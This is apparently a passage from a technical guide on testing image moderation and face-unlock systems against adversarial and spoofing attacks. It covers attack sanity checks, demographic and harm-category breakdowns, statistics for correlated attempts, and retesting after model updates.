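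Testing with full access to the model is the most demanding and usually finds weaknesses with the least computation. Transfer attacks should use several surrogate models, including any public model that the developer started from. For attacks with limited queries, the developer should plot the success rate against both the number of queries and the perturbation size, because a moderation service that resists an attack after ten queries may fail after 10,000.

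Developers can detect a faulty attack by checking its results against three expectations. An attack with full access to the model should succeed at least as often as one transferred from another model. Computed perturbations should work better than random noise of the same size. If the perturbation budget is large enough to replace the whole picture, the success rate should approach 100%. If any of these expectations fails, the attack probably can't follow the model's gradients, and the developer should fix it before claiming that the model is robust. The attack must also account for any blur, compression or other filter in the pipeline.

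Physical tests need the controls that the RealAI report lacked: the same glasses without the pattern, and a plain photo of the owner. If the photo works as well as the patterned glasses, the developer should fix liveness detection first.

### People and harm categories

Human judges should decide where each curve ends. For moderation, the judges should be trained reviewers. They should see the same altered pictures as the model, mixed with unaltered ones, so that the developer knows how often the judges make mistakes without an attack. Results beyond the point they set can stay on the plot but shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

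An average false match rate can hide a group that the system protects badly. NIST requires a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, with the same threshold for all. If two groups of equal size have rates of 0.2 and 1.8 in 10,000, the average meets the limit but the second group does not. Strangers in that group probably also score closer to the threshold before any perturbation, so an impersonator may need a smaller one. FIDO's optional demographic assessment would not detect this problem because it measures only false rejections.

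Moderation results need a similar breakdown by harm category, with enough pictures in each. If a model withstands an attack on 90% of 1,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2 percentage points. For a category with only 50 pictures, it is about ±8 points. Variants of one original don't count as separate pictures in this calculation.

### Why repeated attempts on ten faces are not independent

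The 300-attempt calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but ten attempts with the same photo of one person share the face, the photo and the enrolment. If the photo unlocks the phone once, it will probably do so again.

In an extreme case, a photo unlocks the phone in all ten attempts for one person and in none of the ten attempts for each of nine others. The spoof acceptance rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Treating the 100 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%. But the test shows only that one person in ten was vulnerable, and the 95% interval for that result is about 0.3% to 45%.

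Most cases lie between these extremes. If a test has n people with m attempts each, and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same person, it is worth roughly

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no successful attack:

| People × attempts | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts | Highest true rate still possible (95% confidence) |
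|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 10 × 385 | 3,850 | 20 | 14% |
| 15 × 10 | 150 | 27 | 10% |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |

The second row matches Android's recommendation of 385 attempts per person for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That number comes from a standard formula for independent attempts with a success rate of 50%. By Android's estimate, testing ten people would take 32 hours with 385 attempts each, compared with 50 minutes with ten attempts each. In this example, the extra 31 hours add hardly any information, so the developer would do better to recruit more people.

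Nobody can estimate the correlation from a test in which every attempt fails. In that case, a cautious tester would count each person once, which gives an upper limit of 26% for ten people. If some attacks succeed, the tester can use the resampling method that FIDO prescribes for ordinary errors. A computer repeatedly draws people at random from the test group, with repeats allowed, then draws from each person's attempts and recalculates the rate. In the extreme example, 95% of the recalculated rates fall between 0% and 30%.

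The 30% chance over five attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. If 7% of owners have phones that always open for a photo and the rest have phones that never do, the chance stays at 7% after five attempts, but the vulnerable owners have no protection. Developers should therefore report the attack's success rate for each person as well as the average. A thief who changes the photo, angle or lighting after each failure may also do better than one who repeats the same attempt.

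### Retesting after an update

A new model, threshold, filter or camera driver can change the results, so each update needs another test. The developer should keep a fixed set of clean images and physical artefacts for comparison, but compute new perturbations on the new model. Perturbations saved from the last test were designed for the old model, so they show only how well attacks transfer to the new one and would probably make it look more robust than it is.

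Two versions of a model are easier to compare when they are tested on the same inputs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked pictures, the new model misses 40 that the old one caught and catches 25 that the old one missed. The new model misses 15 more pictures overall, but with only 65 changed decisions, that difference could still be chance, and testing more pictures would settle the question.

Operators who rent a moderation service may not know when its model changes. They can submit a small fixed set of clean and edited pictures every week and repeat the full test if the scores shift.
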